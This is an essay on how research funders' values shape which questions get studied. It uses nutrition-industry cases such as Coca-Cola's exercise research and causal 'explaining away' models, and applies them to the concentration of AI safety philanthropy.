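Once values have some place in inference, though, philosophers need a way to tell acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. Holman and Wilholt (2022), in *The new demarcation problem*, gave this task its name, after Karl Popper's older problem of separating science from pseudoscience. They did not try to solve it, but set out what a solution would have to achieve. Holman, in *The New Demarcation Problem*, a talk on the same theme, borrows G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence until you know why somebody built it. He finds three purposes behind the value-free ideal:

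- Veracity: scientists should pursue the truth.
- Universality: scientists should produce results that anyone can use, including for purposes the researcher did not foresee.
- Authority: scientists should produce a trustworthy body of knowledge that society broadly recognizes as legitimate.

Holman's case study is Primodos, a pregnancy test in which a woman took a large dose of hormones that would bring on menstruation if she was not pregnant. Regulators had to decide what to do about a suspected risk that the test caused birth defects. Fifty years later the British government declassified the records, and how regulators had handled values revived suspicions of a cover-up. Holman argues that no existing proposal for managing values achieves all three purposes.

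A funder who only chooses the questions does not threaten the accuracy of any single study, but can make the research less useful to others and harder for the public to trust. If a company pays only for studies of its own product under its own conditions of use, the results may be true but of little help to anyone else. The public may also reasonably hesitate to rely on a body of true findings if one interested party chose every question behind them.

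Philosophers have given these possibilities less attention than they deserve. De Melo-Martín (2024), in *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction*, observes that the demarcation debate has focused on the "core" of science, meaning experimental design, methods, and the description and interpretation of data. She writes in a footnote that everyone accepts that values legitimately influence the choice of questions, but that there are reasons for concern about what those influences are. This agreement is only limited reassurance for funders, because philosophers were setting the topic aside to argue about inference, and accepting that values may influence the choice of questions is much weaker than claiming that every choice is legitimate.

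A person can accept the value-free ideal for inference and still object to the choice of research questions. Hugh Lacey defends the ideal but has criticized the balance of agricultural research, in which scientists put intensive effort into mass-marketed genetically modified crops and much less into locally based ecological farming.

### Distortion and imposition

De Melo-Martín identifies four worries that critics of values in science tend to conflate, and argues that only two of them require distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate influence. One is epistemic distortion, in which values lead researchers to unreliable results or lead their audience to misunderstand the findings. The other is value imposition, in which some people's values shape the knowledge everyone relies on, and the rest have no say.

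She sets aside the worry about losing public trust because she thinks distrust is justified only where there has been distortion or imposition. She also sets aside the worry that some values are the wrong ones, arguing that many such complaints are really conflicts between values that reasonable people hold. For example, in 2001 the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which had a legal duty to protect two endangered species of fish, called for a complete stop to irrigation from Upper Klamath Lake in Oregon. The National Research Council found no sound scientific basis for the recommendation, a finding that suited the farmers. If both assessments were competent and both took account of the people affected, calling one side's values illegitimate would not resolve the dispute. The same applies when a critic says that AI safety funders care too much about future catastrophes and too little about present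 discrimination. That is a serious disagreement, and the critic may be right, but it does not show that the funders have abused their position.

Whether people distort research depends on how they use their values, not on which values they hold, so foundations are as capable of distorting it as companies are. The risk of distortion is not a reason to stop funders from choosing a topic, as long as they do not also choose the answer.

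Value imposition is harder for funders to avoid, because it can happen even when every study is sound. De Melo-Martín, who is mainly concerned with scientists, argues that they have no special expertise in ethics or politics and do not represent the values of the public, who reasonably disagree. She notes that the imposed values could also be a funder's. Her arguments apply at least as strongly to funders, since wealth is not evidence of good judgement about which of two harms matters more.

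Suppose a foundation pays for ten years of research on how to keep control of advanced AI systems, but for none on how governments might use them to spy on citizens. Legislators then have well-tested safeguards against the first danger and hardly any information about the second. The foundation's priorities have helped determine which laws they can write with confidence, even though nobody has lied to them.

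Whether the foundation has imposed its values on anyone depends, as with capture, on the alternatives. If the surveillance researchers had other funders, the foundation has only added to what legislators know. If it hired most of them away, or if everyone had to follow its priorities to get paid, it has also kept legislators from learning other things. A dominant funder can impose its values by choosing questions, even without meaning to, while a small donor can hardly do so.

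### Can a funder choose the question and leave the evidence alone?

A funder with limited money does not clearly have to choose between questions, because it could draw lots. Douglas recommends this for curiosity-driven research in *A Science Funding System Beyond the Linear Model*, from Issues in Science and Technology. Reviewers would check only that each proposal met a minimum standard of competence and safety, and the agency would then draw proposals until the money ran out. She thinks nobody can know in advance which curiosity-driven research is best, and that reviewers who try to pick it tend to favour cautious projects and previous grant winners.

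Douglas does not recommend lotteries for mission-directed research, which has a practical goal outside science. In her example, the US Department of Defense stopped funding a project on ecological management at military bases when the work no longer helped it manage land, although the science was still interesting. AI safety research is mostly mission-directed, so its funders have good reason to choose the questions. But scarcity does not justify letting one funder make all the choices. A foundation whose staff cannot rank several plausible agendas might also do better to give some of its money by lottery than to pretend they can.

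The claim that choosing a question is not judging evidence is true as far as it goes. A wish to know whether a drug works is no evidence that it does. The difficulty is that funders rarely choose a bare question. Consider three calls for proposals that a funder of AI safety research might issue:

- "How can we tell whether a model is deceiving its users?" Researchers can use any method, and they can report that no method works.
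- "How can interpretability reveal deception?" The funder has now chosen the method and assumed that it will work to some extent.
- "Demonstrate our interpretability tool on these examples of deception." If the examples are easy, the funder has more or less chosen the result.

The funder does not look at any data in these cases. Narrow calls can be reasonable, since engineers need specific problems and a funder may have good evidence that interpretability is promising. They are a problem if the researchers could not report findings the funder would not welcome.

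In *Values in Social Science*, Douglas makes this a general test of a method. She imagines a scientist so convinced that caring for a dog is good training for parenthood that he dismisses every case of a former dog owner abusing a child. He means well and his belief may be true, but his method, like the bisphenol A tests on insensitive rats, could not show him if he were wrong. Douglas distinguishes this from research that ethics forbids. A funder that refuses to pay for a cruel experiment has decided that the knowledge is not worth the suffering, whereas one that pays for an experiment that can have only one result is no longer seeking knowledge.

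Her distinction between direct and indirect roles for values is of little use here, as she acknowledges, because values may legitimately play either role in the choice of methods. Resnik and Elliott object more sharply that companies have manipulated experimental designs and statistical models, and suppressed unfavourable data, without treating their financial interests as evidence for anything. A funder can therefore ensure that only one result is likely without interfering in how that result is interpreted.

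Even a well-motivated restriction on questions can change what a field believes. In the 1960s Stanley Milgram led volunteers to think they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks, and most obeyed instructions to continue. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and stopped after six days because the guards had become abusive. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue that ethical concerns about these studies effectively blocked similar research for nearly thirty years. This left psychologists with weak theories of how groups produce tyranny, and they paid more attention to the brain and to individual thinking. The concerns were reasonable, and nobody had misjudged any data. When Reicher and Haslam ran a mock prison with the BBC, the guards were less oppressive and the prisoners more assertive than in Zimbardo's.

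A funder can choose a question without judging the evidence, as long as it leaves the method open. But a funder that chooses the questions for a whole field also affects which evidence the field will have, and a set of sound studies can mislead if the selection is lopsided.

### Which values, and who decides?

The premise about values has a similar weakness. Values may guide the choice of questions, but not all values are acceptable guides. Kitcher (2024) argues in *The Scientist, Qua Scientist, Is an Ethical Agent* that nobody should take up research meant to show that tobacco is harmless. The objection is to the purpose of the research, so it would hold even if the experiments were impeccable.

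Kitcher's historical example is genetics between 1900 and 1925. Geneticists learned to map genes and to induce mutations. Some also looked for genes for crime and "feeble-mindedness", and for genetic differences between supposed races. These questions mattered to people who wanted to sterilize the "feeble-minded" and turn away immigrants. Kitcher holds that the scientists should have known better, since others protested at the time. He concludes that scientists alone should not choose research directions, because the consequences for public policy are too great.

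His alternative, which he developed in books published in 2001 and 2011, is well-ordered science. Research is well ordered if the questions scientists pursue are those that an ideal deliberation would select. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science’s Social Responsibility* describes the steps:

1. People with different preferences learn about the available lines of research, revise their preferences in the light of what they learn and of one another's needs, and agree on which problems matter and how much.
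2. Impartial experts estimate the chances of solving those problems.
3. A disinterested arbitrator uses the estimates to draw up several possible research agendas.
4. The deliberators vote for the agenda that best reflects the wishes of the community.

Kitcher does not require anyone to hold this conversation, only that the results match what it would produce. He also opposes putting research to an ordinary vote, since badly informed voters might choose badly. According to a review in American Scientist, he calls the existing system "external elitism", because scientists make the decisions together with the "paymasters" who can afford to support research. The description fits AI safety, where the paymasters are companies and a handful of foundations.

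Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, argues that nobody can know what Kitcher's ideal requires. He compares it with the political philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment about justice, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Rawls gave his deliberators a short list of principles and the same basic interests, yet philosophers still dispute what they would choose. Kitcher's deliberators have a harder task because they represent every human perspective, including those of people not yet born, and must produce a complete list of research projects and decide how far to pursue each one. Manuela Fernández Pinto, in *Commercialization and the limits of well ordered science*, argues that Kitcher takes too little account of how much commerce has changed the way research is organized.

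The objection about knowledge seems decisive if well-ordered science is supposed to tell a funder how to divide its budget. No one can say whether ideal deliberators would give interpretability 20 or 40 percent of the money for AI safety. But Kitcher now describes such ideals as diagnostic tools, which help people notice when a decision has excluded someone's point of view or relied on unsupported claims. The objection doesn't rule out this more modest use because, as Larroulet Philippi himself points out, following the economist Amartya Sen, we can often recognize an improvement without knowing what perfection would look like.

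Medical research offers a clear case. Critics have claimed that only 10 percent of health research spending goes to the diseases that cause 90 percent of the world's disease burden. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, rejects Kitcher's ideal but agrees that the neglect of some diseases of the poor would fail any plausible standard of equality. Few disputes between AI safety agendas are so clear, because supporters of different agendas usually disagree about what will work rather than about whose lives count.

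The philosopher of science Miriam Solomon has proposed that a field should divide its effort between theories in proportion to their empirical successes, and should not cluster around one theory for purely social or political reasons. AI safety funders would struggle to apply the first part of this standard, since they have little evidence yet of which agendas work. The second part is easier to apply. It counts against backing an agenda mainly because the funder's staff and their friends already work on it, even if everyone involved is sincere.

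A funder may let its values guide its choice of questions, but it should be able to defend that choice to the people it affects. A funder who believes that extinction is worse than unemployment could do so, even though some of those people would reject the belief, but one who wants to stop anyone finding out about a harm could not.

### Whose money is it?

Keren gives the strongest support for the donor's freedom to choose. He argues that if people have a right to their property, then within certain constraints they should decide how to use it, rather than a real or imagined vote. He also denies that the usual reasons for democracy support Kitcher's ideal. One such reason is that taking part in elections may improve citizens' characters, which an imaginary election can't do.

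His argument implies that a donor need not follow somebody else's research agenda, but it does not show that the donor's own agenda is good. Keren agrees with Kitcher that we need some standard for judging the direction of science.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, thinks that people who talk of a funder's "own money" leave out both power and tax. In a public conversation with Alexander Berger in July 2026, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he described big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". He told a story about Bill Gates watching a documentary on a social studies curriculum while exercising, and deciding to try the curriculum in American schools. Reich said he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but not the money to act on them. He thinks a democratic society should scrutinize this power,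 and should not exempt it because the donor is generous.

The tax subsidy can be large. Donors pay no capital gains tax when they give away shares that have risen in value, and the deduction is worth more to donors with higher tax rates. Berger, who defends large-scale giving, says the effective subsidy can approach two to one for a donor in the top bracket, while someone who does not itemize deductions gets none. If he means two dollars of lost tax for every dollar the donor gives up, the public bears nearly two thirds of the cost.

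Even so, the subsidy alone doesn't give the public a right to choose the questions. A state may subsidize giving because it wants many people, not only officials, to decide which causes deserve support. But that is a poor defence of a system in which the richest donors get the largest subsidy per dollar. Berger himself says the tax rules create "plutocratic biases".

Berger's main reply is that large gifts are the same kind of act as small ones. He came to philanthropy by asking what he owed to other people, and he sees a billionaire's giving, like anyone else's, as an attempt to act on a personal vision of the good. He thinks that requiring a public justification for everything would leave too little room for individual freedom. This is persuasive about donors' motives but less so about the effects of their gifts, because someone who gives $100 million to an AI safety group may be able to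 decide whether a line of research exists, which someone who gives $100 cannot do.

Reich defends foundations as a means of discovery. Companies need profits and politicians need to win the next election, but a foundation can pay for experiments that may take decades to succeed. He thinks it should then present the successful ones to the public, usually through a legislature, which can decide whether to adopt them. This makes the philanthropist a petitioner to government, a role Reich says few founders enjoy.

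This defence suits AI safety research because the work is uncertain, may take years to produce results, and could yield a test or safeguard that governments adopt. But it also puts demands on funders. Reich criticizes those who give a grantee one year to produce measurable results and then refuse to renew, because they give up the advantage that justifies their existence. He also suspects that Coefficient Giving has sometimes looked too far ahead, and says that claims about the distant future are mostly guesswork.

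A funder that makes long-shot bets is hard to hold to account. Berger says that Coefficient Giving practises "hits-based giving", in which 1 percent of grants may produce all the value. If each of 100 grants had an independent 1 percent chance of being a hit, even a funder that chose well would have a 37 percent chance of no hits, so outsiders cannot judge the funder by its success rate alone. They also need to know why it made each bet and what it would count as failure. A foundation that does not disclose this cannot claim to be running experiments for the public.

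Berger sees a wider role for philanthropy than discovery. A malaria vaccine mainly helps people who can't vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies, and he makes similar arguments for farm animals and for people who would move to a city if it built more homes. He told Smith that philanthropy suits "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument but may never attract most voters or a market. He thought AI safety was a good example, because people found it weird when his organization took it up about ten years earlier. He says groups such as Redwood Research would not exist without philanthropy. In July 2026, after AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach.

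Redwood's part in the investigation is good evidence that an early, unpopular bet produced useful expertise, but it doesn't show that the funder should choose alone. Many bad ideas also lack majority support, so somebody has to judge whether the ethical argument for a cause is strong, and in Berger's account the donor does. His examples also differ in who they affect. A malaria vaccine mostly affects those who choose to take it, but if an AI safety agenda makes dangerous systems easier to build, as some critics think interpretability may, everyone bears the risk. For research of that kind, Reich seems right to require that philanthropists eventually win public approval, even if they should not have to win it before they start.

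Reich and Berger agree more than one would expect from their theories. Reich advises new donors who want to give quickly without hiring a large staff to use organizations like Coefficient Giving, and he sat on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Coefficient Giving grew out of. Asterisk, which hosted their conversation, also receives money from Coefficient Giving. Reich's advice is sensible for each donor, but if most donors followed it, one organization would choose the questions for all of them. Berger expects the donors of well under half of the new money to defer to existing organizations such as his.

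Sometimes even a funder who pays the whole cost should not control the research. Douglas thinks public accountability is less pressing for commercial research than for taxpayer-funded research, but she makes an exception for studies that regulators use to approve a product. Drug companies usually run these studies themselves, which invites sponsorship bias. She therefore endorses a proposal by the philosopher Julian Reiss, under which a company would pay a fee to an independent institute that would hire researchers without ties to the industry. The company would still decide what to invent, but not how to test the product's safety. The same reasoning would apply to AI safety studies if a government began to rely on them before allowing a model's release.

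The four-premise argument still applies almost unchanged to someone who gives $10,000 to a favourite agenda. The money is theirs, they displace nobody, and other donors can pay for whatever they leave out. The argument gives much less support to a funder that supplies most of a field's money. Such a funder may still choose the questions, even on moral grounds that many people reject. But because its choices largely determine what everyone else can find out, it should publish its reasons, leave researchers free to pick their methods, and pay for some work on questions it would not have chosen.

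## How sound studies of selected questions can mislead

Even when a funder lets researchers choose their methods and every study it pays for is sound, those studies can still mislead the people who rely on them. The philosopher Saana Jukola makes this case about nutrition science. Critics of that field usually ask whether food companies have corrupted researchers or lowered the quality of their studies. Jukola thinks the critics are right to worry about commercial money but focus too much on individual researchers and studies. Health ministries base dietary guidelines on a whole body of evidence, so she argues that we should judge whether that body of evidence is trustworthy.

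Jukola's argument extends Wilholt's point that people need shared standards in order to trust results they have not checked. Wilholt was mainly concerned with how scientists test a claim, and Jukola adds what they choose to study. Society assigns a field like nutrition both epistemic goals, such as understanding how the body works or giving up mistaken beliefs, and practical goals, such as finding treatments. In her view, commercial funding becomes a problem when the evidence available to policymakers no longer reflects a shared sense of which goals matter. With 100 good trials of vitamin pills and two of whole diets, for example, the ministry could say a lot about pills but very little about diets.

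Jukola's standard lets critics look for agenda bias without having to find a culprit. Many companies and institutions decide separately which nutrition research to fund, and perhaps none of them intended the resulting mix of studies.

Findings about one cause of a harm can change what a careful reader believes about another cause. The ministry therefore may not be able to correct for a lopsided body of evidence just by being less confident about whatever scientists have neglected.

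### How research on exercise changes beliefs about soda

Freeborn and O'Connor explain industrial distraction with causal models. A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table giving the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. In their introductory example, colds and pollen both cause sneezing. A high pollen count by itself is no evidence about whether you have a cold. But if you are sneezing, a high count makes a cold less likely because pollen could account for the sneezing, an effect known as explaining away.

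A company can exploit explaining away by drawing attention to other causes of a harm its product contributes to. Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos, air pollution and early marriage as causes of lung disease. Coca-Cola funded and publicized research on exercise, which shifted attention from sugary drinks to inactivity as a cause of obesity.

The table below restates Freeborn and O'Connor's Coca-Cola example for 1,000 imaginary populations. In 800 of them people drink a lot of soda, in 800 they get little exercise, and the two habits are independent. The "before" columns show how likely an observer initially thinks obesity is to rise. She then learns from sound research that lack of exercise matters more than she thought. She has learned nothing new about how many populations have rising obesity, so she keeps that total at 836.

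| Habits | Populations | Chance of rising obesity, before | Expected cases, before | Chance, after | Expected cases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much soda, little exercise | 640 | 90% | 576 | 95% | 608 |
| Little exercise only | 160 | 80% | 128 | 90% | 144 |
| Much soda only | 160 | 80% | 128 | 50% | 80 |
| Neither | 40 | 10% | 4 | 10% | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 836 | | 836 |

The research on exercise accounts for 48 more cases than before. To keep the total the same, she has to take those 48 cases from the populations that only drink soda. Her estimate for soda alone therefore falls from 80 to 50 percent, even though nobody has told her anything about soda.

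If her other beliefs are correct, 50 percent is the right figure for soda, and the exercise research has corrected an error. But suppose soda alone really does carry an 80 percent chance and the true total is 884 cases. Then she was right about soda at first and slightly wrong about the total. The new findings are true and her arithmetic is correct, but she is now badly wrong about soda. With equally good studies of soda, she would have seen that she should change the total instead.

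This could lead her to oppose a good policy. Heavy soda drinking actually raises the chance of rising obesity by 18 percentage points, averaged over active and sedentary populations. She estimated the effect at 22 points before she read the exercise research and at 12 points afterwards. If ending heavy soda drinking is worthwhile only when the effect is above 15 points, she would have been right to support it before reading the research and is wrong to oppose it now.

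The drop from 80 to 50 percent is an extreme case, because it depends on her holding so many other beliefs fixed. An observer who was unsure of the total would raise her estimate of it a little and blame soda a little less. Freeborn and O'Connor acknowledge that without such assumptions the problem has no single answer, and that the two habits may be correlated in real life.

They also give a version in which the observer is unsure whether each habit causes obesity at all. She starts out 60 percent confident that soda does and 40 percent confident that a sedentary lifestyle does. When she learns that obesity is rising, her confidence in both goes up, to 77 percent for soda. When she then learns for certain that sedentary lifestyles are a cause, her confidence about soda falls to 63 percent, because the rise in obesity, which had been good evidence against soda, is now only weak evidence.

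A reader who knows that Coca-Cola chose the topic can try to allow for it, but only roughly, because she does not know what the missing studies of soda would have found.

### Remedies and side effects

Companies can also point to a remedy. The sugar industry promoted research on enzymes that would break up dental plaque and on a vaccine against tooth decay. In Freeborn and O'Connor's model, an observer who sees tooth decay rising is 93 percent confident that sugar is a cause, but only 75 percent confident if she comes to believe there is an effective vaccine. A company can promote a remedy and a rival cause together, as the tobacco industry did with filters and asbestos. When the model includes a rival cause, belief in a remedy lowers the observer's confidence that the product is to blame from 76 to 63 percent and raises her confidence that the rival is to blame from 54 to 77 percent.

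Freeborn and O'Connor think that promoting a remedy as a distraction usually involves a false claim, because a remedy that worked would need no propaganda. For example, there is no tooth decay vaccine, and cigarette filters do not prevent the harms of smoking. Carbon capture is a harder case, since it may one day greatly reduce the harm from fossil fuels. Freeborn and O'Connor still call the industry's promotion of it a distraction, because its benefits are not yet clear.

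A third method is to emphasize the side effects of a policy the industry dislikes. Suppose an observer gives a value of 1 to reducing global warming and −1 to harming birds. She thinks wind power has an 80 percent chance of reducing warming and a 50 percent chance of harming birds, for an expected value of 0.3. If good research raises her estimate of the chance of harm to birds to 90 percent, the expected value falls to −0.1, and she turns against wind power. Her estimate is now more accurate, but she has not learned that fossil fuels harm birds much more.

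This result depends heavily on her giving birds and the climate equal weight. If reducing warming counted ten times as much, the expected value would fall only from 7.5 to 7.1, and she would still support wind power. This kind of distraction therefore works best when the decision was already close, or when people are unsure how to compare the two effects.

### What Coca-Cola paid for

Coca-Cola spent $1.5 million to create the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of academics who presented obesity as a matter of balancing calories with exercise. A campaign group obtained the company's internal proposal for the network through a freedom of information request, and Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues analysed it in *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (2018). The proposal described the science of energy balance as a "weapon" in a "growing war between the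 public health community and private industry", and included a plan to present the network as an "honest broker".

Coca-Cola also helped to choose topics at conferences. According to *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health*, emails show the company's chief health and science officer helping to select what researchers sponsored by Coca-Cola would present at the 2012 and 2014 congresses. The company had told those researchers that it played no part in choosing the topics or speakers for the 2012 congress.

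Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?*, found 389 articles that acknowledged money from Coca-Cola or its affiliates, with an emphasis on physical activity and energy balance. They also tried to reconstruct the lists of funded researchers that the company published after the network became a scandal. Using the company's criteria, they found 907 authors, only 42 of whom were on its lists. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because not every author of a paper holds the grant. But 152 papers had no listed author at all.

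Alice Fabbri, Taylor Holland and Lisa Bero started from the websites of ten large food companies, but only two gave enough detail to trace the research they had funded. *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*, published by Cambridge University Press, summarizes the results. Of 204 publications from 37 projects, 40.7 percent were about physical activity and 22.1 percent were about single nutrients, which a company can add to a product and advertise. Only 2 percent were about dietary patterns.

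These figures combine two very different agendas. Mars, the chocolate maker, accounted for 24 of the publications, and 23 of those were about nutrients. Without the Mars publications, the share about physical activity rises to about 46 percent and the share about nutrients falls to about 12 percent. Each company seems to have funded the topic that suited its own products. But Fabbri and her colleagues did not compare these studies with studies that had other funding, so their percentages do not show how far either company departed from what nutrition researchers would have studied anyway.

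Exercise seems to be a real but secondary factor in obesity. *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including hunter-gatherers, farmers and people in industrialized countries. According to the abstract reproduced by TABLE (2025), a platform for debate about food, lower energy expenditure accounted for roughly one-tenth of the extra body fat associated with economic development, and diet appeared to play a far greater role. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of soda, and it provides little evidence about the other benefits of exercise. But a ministry that based its obesity policy on Coca-Cola's research would concentrate on the smaller part of the problem.

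### How far sponsorship shifts topics and results

Evidence from other industries is mostly consistent with this. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review by Fabbri, Bero and colleagues of 36 studies of industry's influence on research agendas. In 19, researchers compared topics by sponsor and found that companies favour products and activities they can sell. Another seven drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which showed companies promoting agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. The remaining ten drew on researchers' accounts of their experience. Industry money was associated with a shift towards applied work with commercial uses, but researchers disagreed about how much say industry should have, and those who accepted its money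 tended to be more comfortable with its role.

The tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research is a clear example. In a talk recorded by the National Academies, Bero said that none of the center's peer-reviewed projects dealt with secondhand smoke. They covered topics such as carpet fumes and whether an office plant improves the air. The center also funded work on secondhand smoke, but without peer review, and the industry used that work in court.

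Not all the evidence shows that industry funding shifts research topics. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017), by Fabbri, Nicholas Chartres and Bero, found no statistically significant difference in topics between industry-funded and other long-term observational studies of diet and obesity. Few of the studies disclosed industry funding, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. Scholars also disagree about whether commerce has skewed university research as a whole. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that much of the research on this question relies on surveys and interviews, and researchers may not notice what influences their choice of topic.

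We have better measurements of how sponsorship affects results. Sismondo's figure comes from the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which found that industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked. If 50 of every 100 other trials had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 industry trials would. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.17 to 1.37, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The National Academies' record of Bero's talk gives the figure as "about 30 times", which must be a slip. The reviewers could not tell whether industry trials were more favourable about side effects, because only four papers had compared them. They did find that the conclusions of industry studies agreed less often with the studies' own results, so a reader who looks only at the conclusions may get a more favourable picture than the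 data support.

Companies might get better results because they test better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this possibility by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. The observable features of the trials did not explain the difference, but publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to stay unpublished, was an important factor. Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may overcome this bias.

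The effect varies a good deal between fields. The University of Sydney's *Full extent of bias into food industry research remains unknown* (2016) describes a 2016 meta-analysis in which industry-funded nutrition studies were somewhat more likely to reach favourable conclusions, but the difference was not statistically significant. A later study found a much larger gap, with 56 percent of nutrition papers with industry involvement reaching conclusions favourable to industry, against 10 percent of the rest, according to Times Higher Education's *Industry-backed research ‘much more supportive’ of Big Food* (2020). The choice of topics may partly explain this gap. A study of whether cocoa helps the heart can favour a chocolate company, whereas a study of school lunches probably can't.

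*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the reverse effect in animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. This may be partly because a company deciding whether to pay for human trials has a strong reason to want an accurate answer. Even so, 18 of 19 studies with industry funding drew conclusions favourable to the statin, compared with 21 of 28 studies without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

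Companies can bias a field by choosing whom to fund, even when every study passes the usual quality checks and no researcher changes an opinion. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, by Holman and Bruner, describes how cardiologists once disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. A cautious group at Harvard wanted to measure whether patients survived, which took years. Others counted irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Manufacturers funded those who counted beats, who already believed in their method, and cancelled their contracts with one of them when he began to find deadly side effects. The researchers who kept their funding published prolifically, wrote textbooks and advised regulators, and their method became standard until a large trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. Holman and Bruner reproduced the effect in a simulation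 of 20 honest researchers who used different methods, with newcomers most likely to learn from the most productive. When industry funded only researchers whose methods favored an inferior treatment, the community settled on the better one less often. Public grants to the most productive researchers made this worse, because industry money had helped make them productive. Public grants helped when the agency ignored industry-funded work.

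### What sponsors can say in reply

A defender of Coca-Cola could give a good reply to anyone who wants scientists to refuse such work: exercise matters, and somebody should study it. Freeborn and O'Connor agree that research into several causes of a harm is important, and they cite historians who found that the sugar industry's studies of dietary fat in the mid-twentieth century were high-quality work by mainstream scientists. Meanwhile, the egg and dairy industries were paying for research on sugar and heart disease. Rival sponsors like these each fill part of the gap the other leaves, but neither has much reason to study a cause that would embarrass both, or one whose discovery would profit nobody.

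Intent is also hard to prove. Without the proposal that campaigners obtained through their freedom of information request, a critic of Coca-Cola could only have guessed at the company's reasons from the topics it funded, and most sponsors' internal documents stay private. Freeborn and O'Connor's definition refers to purpose, since they describe companies as choosing distracting topics "cynically". But they add that scientists' values, journalists' incentives and social media algorithms can skew the public's picture of causes in the same way without anyone planning it. A critic needs evidence of intent to accuse a company of manipulation, but not to show that a body of evidence is lopsided. A funder without a commercial motive can therefore also mislead people by accident.

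The best defence of industry funding is that sponsors pay to study questions nobody else would fund. In Scientific American's *Food-Industry-Backed Research Gives Results Funders Want, New Analysis Shows*, Davis, who defends industry funding, says nutrition science needs it because American government support has plateaued for decades. If Coca-Cola had funded no studies, there might have been less research on exercise and no increase in research on soda.

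That would still have been a loss to people who wanted to know about exercise. But the observer in the table went wrong even though she had lost no soda studies. A funder that only adds sound studies can mislead people who don't notice what it has left out. It does less harm if other funders cover the neglected causes, or if people discussing its results mention them.

Another option is to keep industry's money but change who chooses the questions. Freeborn and O'Connor suggest that a public body could collect industry's contributions and distribute them in the public interest, and Davis agrees that an independent pool would be ideal. Such a body would have to avoid simply rewarding the scientists industry had already made successful. It might also raise less money, since companies would have less reason to give if they could no longer choose the topics.

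### When a field disagrees about its goal

Jukola's standard works well for nutrition because most people agree that dietary research should help people eat more healthily. Researchers can also estimate roughly how much each cause contributes, as McGrosky and colleagues did. Neither is true of AI safety. People disagree about which harms matter most, and even those who agree about the harm disagree about which agendas would prevent it. Since nobody knows the correct proportions of funding, a critic can't show that a funder is biased by counting its grants.

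The standard is easier to apply to a single decision. Suppose a legislature wants to know why a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Possible causes include careless users, the way the company trained the model, and a hurried release. If nearly all the research is about careless users, explaining away will lead even a careful legislator to put too little blame on the other two causes. People with opposite views about the long-term future of AI could agree on this list and check whether each cause had been studied by someone without a stake in the answer.

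Much AI safety research is about remedies, so carbon capture is a closer parallel than exercise. Freeborn and O'Connor's remark that a working remedy needs no propaganda offers little reassurance here, since nobody knows yet whether today's alignment methods will work on much more capable systems. A sound study may show that a method makes a current model behave better. Legislators who read ten such studies could reasonably become less worried about the next model, but they would be misled if the method failed on that model and nobody had funded research to find out. This could happen whether the funder was a company selling a model or a foundation that sincerely believed in the method.

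## One dominant funder with good motives

A foundation that pays for most of a field's research may have nothing to sell, publish the reasons for its grants, and let grantees choose their methods and report whatever they find. Critics could still object to its size. Whether size alone does harm depends partly on how a field should divide its people and money between rival approaches, which philosophers of science call the division of cognitive labour.

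### Why a field should back agendas it doubts

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so every chemist uses them. In the story they are still working on the problem, because only the models would have solved it. Each chemist chose reasonably, but the community did badly because one more person studying photographs added less than the first model-builder would have.

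It can therefore make sense for a scientist to work on a theory she thinks is probably false, as long as others are working on the one she believes. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their stubbornness, even if it was irrational.

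He also works out when a community should divide its effort. In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with n workers is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance that it would succeed with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra workers. If there are N workers and two methods, only one of which can succeed, the best number to assign to the more promising method is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

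Dividing the workers is best whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. This is more likely when there are many workers, both methods respond quickly to effort, and their prospects are similar.

Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" in charge of all research. She would divide researchers among several methods, which they might fail to do themselves if each simply picked the best one. A dominant funder has similar power and could use it to keep an unpopular agenda alive. But real funders sometimes misjudge the merits of a theory, which Kitcher's monarch never does.

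### Ten grants and three agendas

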